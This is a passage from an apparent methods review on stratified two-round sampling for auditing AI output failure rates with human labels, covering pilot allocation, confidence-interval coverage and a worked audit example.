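- The most cautious method counts each pilot label only for itself and lets the second-round labels represent the rest of the stratum. Choi and colleagues propose the same estimate for two-round audits. It is unbiased but wastes most of the pilot.
- Another method combines the two rounds with weights chosen in advance and is also unbiased.
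- Pooling averages all the labels in a stratum, which can cause bias if the pilot results determined the second-round sample sizes.

The next table gives the number of systems, out of 19, for which each design had a lower squared error than a single round of 250 labels with proportional allocation.

| Use of pilot labels | Second round allocated by scores | Second round allocated by pilot results |
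|---|---|---|
| Each counts only for itself | 4 | 0 |
| Weights chosen in advance | 12 | 1 |
| Pooling | 17 | 14 |

The cautious method raised the squared error by about 19% even when the allocation stayed proportional throughout. In an audit of a million outputs, using 200 of 1,000 labels for a pilot would raise the squared error by 25%, because the estimate would depend almost entirely on the other 800.

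With pooling, allocating by scores beat the learned rule for all 19 systems. Part of the score-based allocation's success came from the proportional first round, which kept the judge's overconfidence from determining how the whole budget was allocated. For the system with the 71.7% increase in error, the increase fell to 25%. An auditor can get this benefit without looking at the pilot results, in which case pooling is unbiased.

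The learned rule did better when the researchers averaged its allocation with another one. The next table compares these versions with allocation by scores, all with pooling. Coverage is the share of simulated audits in which the nominal 95% interval contained the true rate.

| Allocation of the second round | Systems with lower error than scores alone | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Scores alone | | 93.75–95.08% |
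| Learned | 0 of 19 | 75.24–91.22% |
| Half learned, half proportional | 8 of 19 | 92.17–94.02% |
| Half learned, half by scores | 17 of 19 | 88.09–93.54% |

Averaging the learned and score-based allocations lowered the squared error by a median of 7.4%. The judge's scores and the pilot have different errors, so the average avoids the worst of either.

On the preference data, the same average helped in only one of eight configurations (combinations of a quantity to estimate and a judge). The main reason is probably that human preferences varied by similar amounts in every stratum, so even the best possible allocation would have lowered the squared error by only 0.97% to 3.33% in six of the eight configurations. For the question-answering systems, the possible reduction was 7.80% to 69.34%. A pilot of a few labels per stratum is too noisy to capture a gain of 3%, but it can capture part of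 a large one.

In every simulated pilot for one preference configuration, at least one stratum showed no variation. The rule then treated the pilot's estimates as unusable and allocated the sample by stratum size instead, so the pilot never changed the allocation.

Audits of rare failures can gain more, as in the running example. But with only five pilot labels, the auditor would almost never find a failure in A, so the auditor needs a larger pilot as well as a cautious rule.

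The baseline also affects how useful adaptation appears. Liu and colleagues tested RobustASI, a method that uses a pilot and judge scores to set each output's chance of selection. It beat a version that gave every output an equal chance for 18 of the 19 systems, but it beat proportional sampling within score strata for only four. It also exceeded its planned number of labels in about 48% of runs.

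### Intervals and comparisons between systems

Confidence intervals can be unreliable even when the estimate and its variance estimate are both unbiased. When Liu and colleagues used the learned allocation and combined the rounds with weights chosen in advance, nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate 85% to 93% of the time. The variance estimates were right on average, but their median was 55% to 75% of the true variance. The intervals were therefore too narrow in most audits and much wider in a few. When they used the true variance instead, coverage rose to between 94% and 95%.

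Pooling under the learned allocation also produced biased estimates, so substituting the true variance raised the coverage only to between 87% and 95%. Coverage came close to 95% for every system only after the researchers also subtracted the bias, which was as large as 1.83 percentage points.

Small strata make intervals less reliable even with a fixed plan. With 100 labels allocated by judge confidence, intervals for one question-answering system covered the true value only 86% of the time. An auditor can check for this problem by simulating her whole procedure on an earlier, fully labelled collection, using the planned number of labels.

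An allocation that improves most individual estimates can make it harder to identify the best system. With 250 labels per system, allocation by judge confidence lowered the squared error for 13 of the 19 systems, but it identified the best system less often than proportional allocation did (97.21% of simulations, compared with 99.07%). Squared error rose for the other six systems, including the best one, where it rose by about half. An auditor who wants to compare systems should therefore test a design on that comparison.

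### Changing strata during an audit

None of these studies split or merged strata in response to human labels. Before any labelling began, Choi and colleagues merged strata that contained few answers, and Marchesin and colleagues merged strata whose model scores barely varied. Mozer and colleagues allow strata to depend on a model's predictions but not on the human scores. Liu and colleagues recommend fixing the strata in advance. They suggest merging strata with few labels if intervals prove unreliable, but did not test this.

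The evidence for changing strata during an audit therefore comes from the theory and simulations described earlier, which mostly involve problems with less noise than human verdicts. An auditor who changes strata should make sure her estimate stays valid even if the new strata are useless.

### A worked audit

The following audit of the million outputs uses two rounds, one split and two merges. The auditor has no automatic judge, so she starts with groups A to D. If she had judge scores, she could stratify by score instead and follow the same steps.

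1. She fixes the rules. The audit will use exactly 1,000 labels in two rounds of 500, and each round's estimate will count for half of the final one. She may split a stratum by request type, language or length, provided each part has at least 15 labels and 10,000 outputs.
2. She allocates the first round. Knowing nothing about the failure rates, she chooses numbers about halfway between proportional and equal allocation. She draws the outputs at random within each group and shuffles them together before the reviewer sees them.
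3. She looks for a split. The 80 labels in C include 60 from C1, with 3 failures, and 20 from C2, the request type with most of the failures, with 13. If request type had no connection with failure, a difference this large would arise about once in ten million samples, so chance is an unlikely explanation even though she tried several features.
4. She looks for merges. B and C1 have similar failure rates, at 3.6% and 5%. C2 and D fail at 65% and 50%, but their standard deviations are almost the same. Merging each pair leaves three strata.
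5. She allocates the second round. From the first-round labels, she estimates standard deviations of 0.064 in A, 0.195 in B and C1 together, and 0.494 in C2 and D together. Neyman allocation would give these strata 195, 219 and 86 labels. She averages this with proportional allocation and rounds to 270, 175 and 55.
6. She draws new outputs at random from the three strata and calculates the second estimate from those labels alone.

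The results are typical for the true failure rates:

| Round | Stratum | Outputs | Labels | Failures | Contribution to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 700,000 | 240 | 1 | 0.29% |
| 1 | B | 200,000 | 110 | 4 | 0.73% |
| 1 | C | 80,000 | 80 | 16 | 1.60% |
| 1 | D | 20,000 | 70 | 35 | 1.00% |
| 2 | A | 700,000 | 270 | 1 | 0.26% |
| 2 | B and C1 | 260,000 | 175 | 7 | 1.04% |
| 2 | C2 and D | 40,000 | 55 | 32 | 2.33% |

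Each contribution is the stratum weight times the sampled failure rate. The first round gives an estimate of 3.62% with a standard error of 0.60 points, and the second gives 3.63% with a standard error of 0.54. Their average is 3.62%. Its standard error is

$$\tfrac12\sqrt{0.60^2+0.54^2}\approx 0.40$$

percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from 2.8% to 4.4%. The estimate is unbiased even if the split and the merges were mistakes, because the first-round estimate keeps the original groups.

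This design has a standard error of 0.42 points, calculated from the true failure rates, compared with 0.54 for proportional allocation and 0.60 for a simple random sample. If the auditor had used the first-round allocation for all 1,000 labels, the standard error would have been 0.44. Most of the gain over proportional allocation came from the good starting allocation, and adapting it lowered the variance by only about 9%. Adaptation would have mattered more if the starting allocation had been worse.

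The interval contains the true rate slightly less often than it should, about 94% of the time by a rough calculation, mainly because A has so few failures. About 8% of such audits would find no failures in A in either round, and the interval would then be too narrow and centred too low. In that case the auditor should also report that A's failure rate could be as high as 0.6%, which would add 0.4 points to the overall rate.

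Before publishing, she checks the reviewer's error rates on a calibration set and, if necessary, corrects the estimate and widens the interval. If the reviewer made no errors, she reports that about 36,000 of the million outputs fail, with a 95% interval of about 28,000 to 44,000. She also publishes the rules from step 1, the strata used in each round and the number of labels in each, so that others can repeat the calculation.
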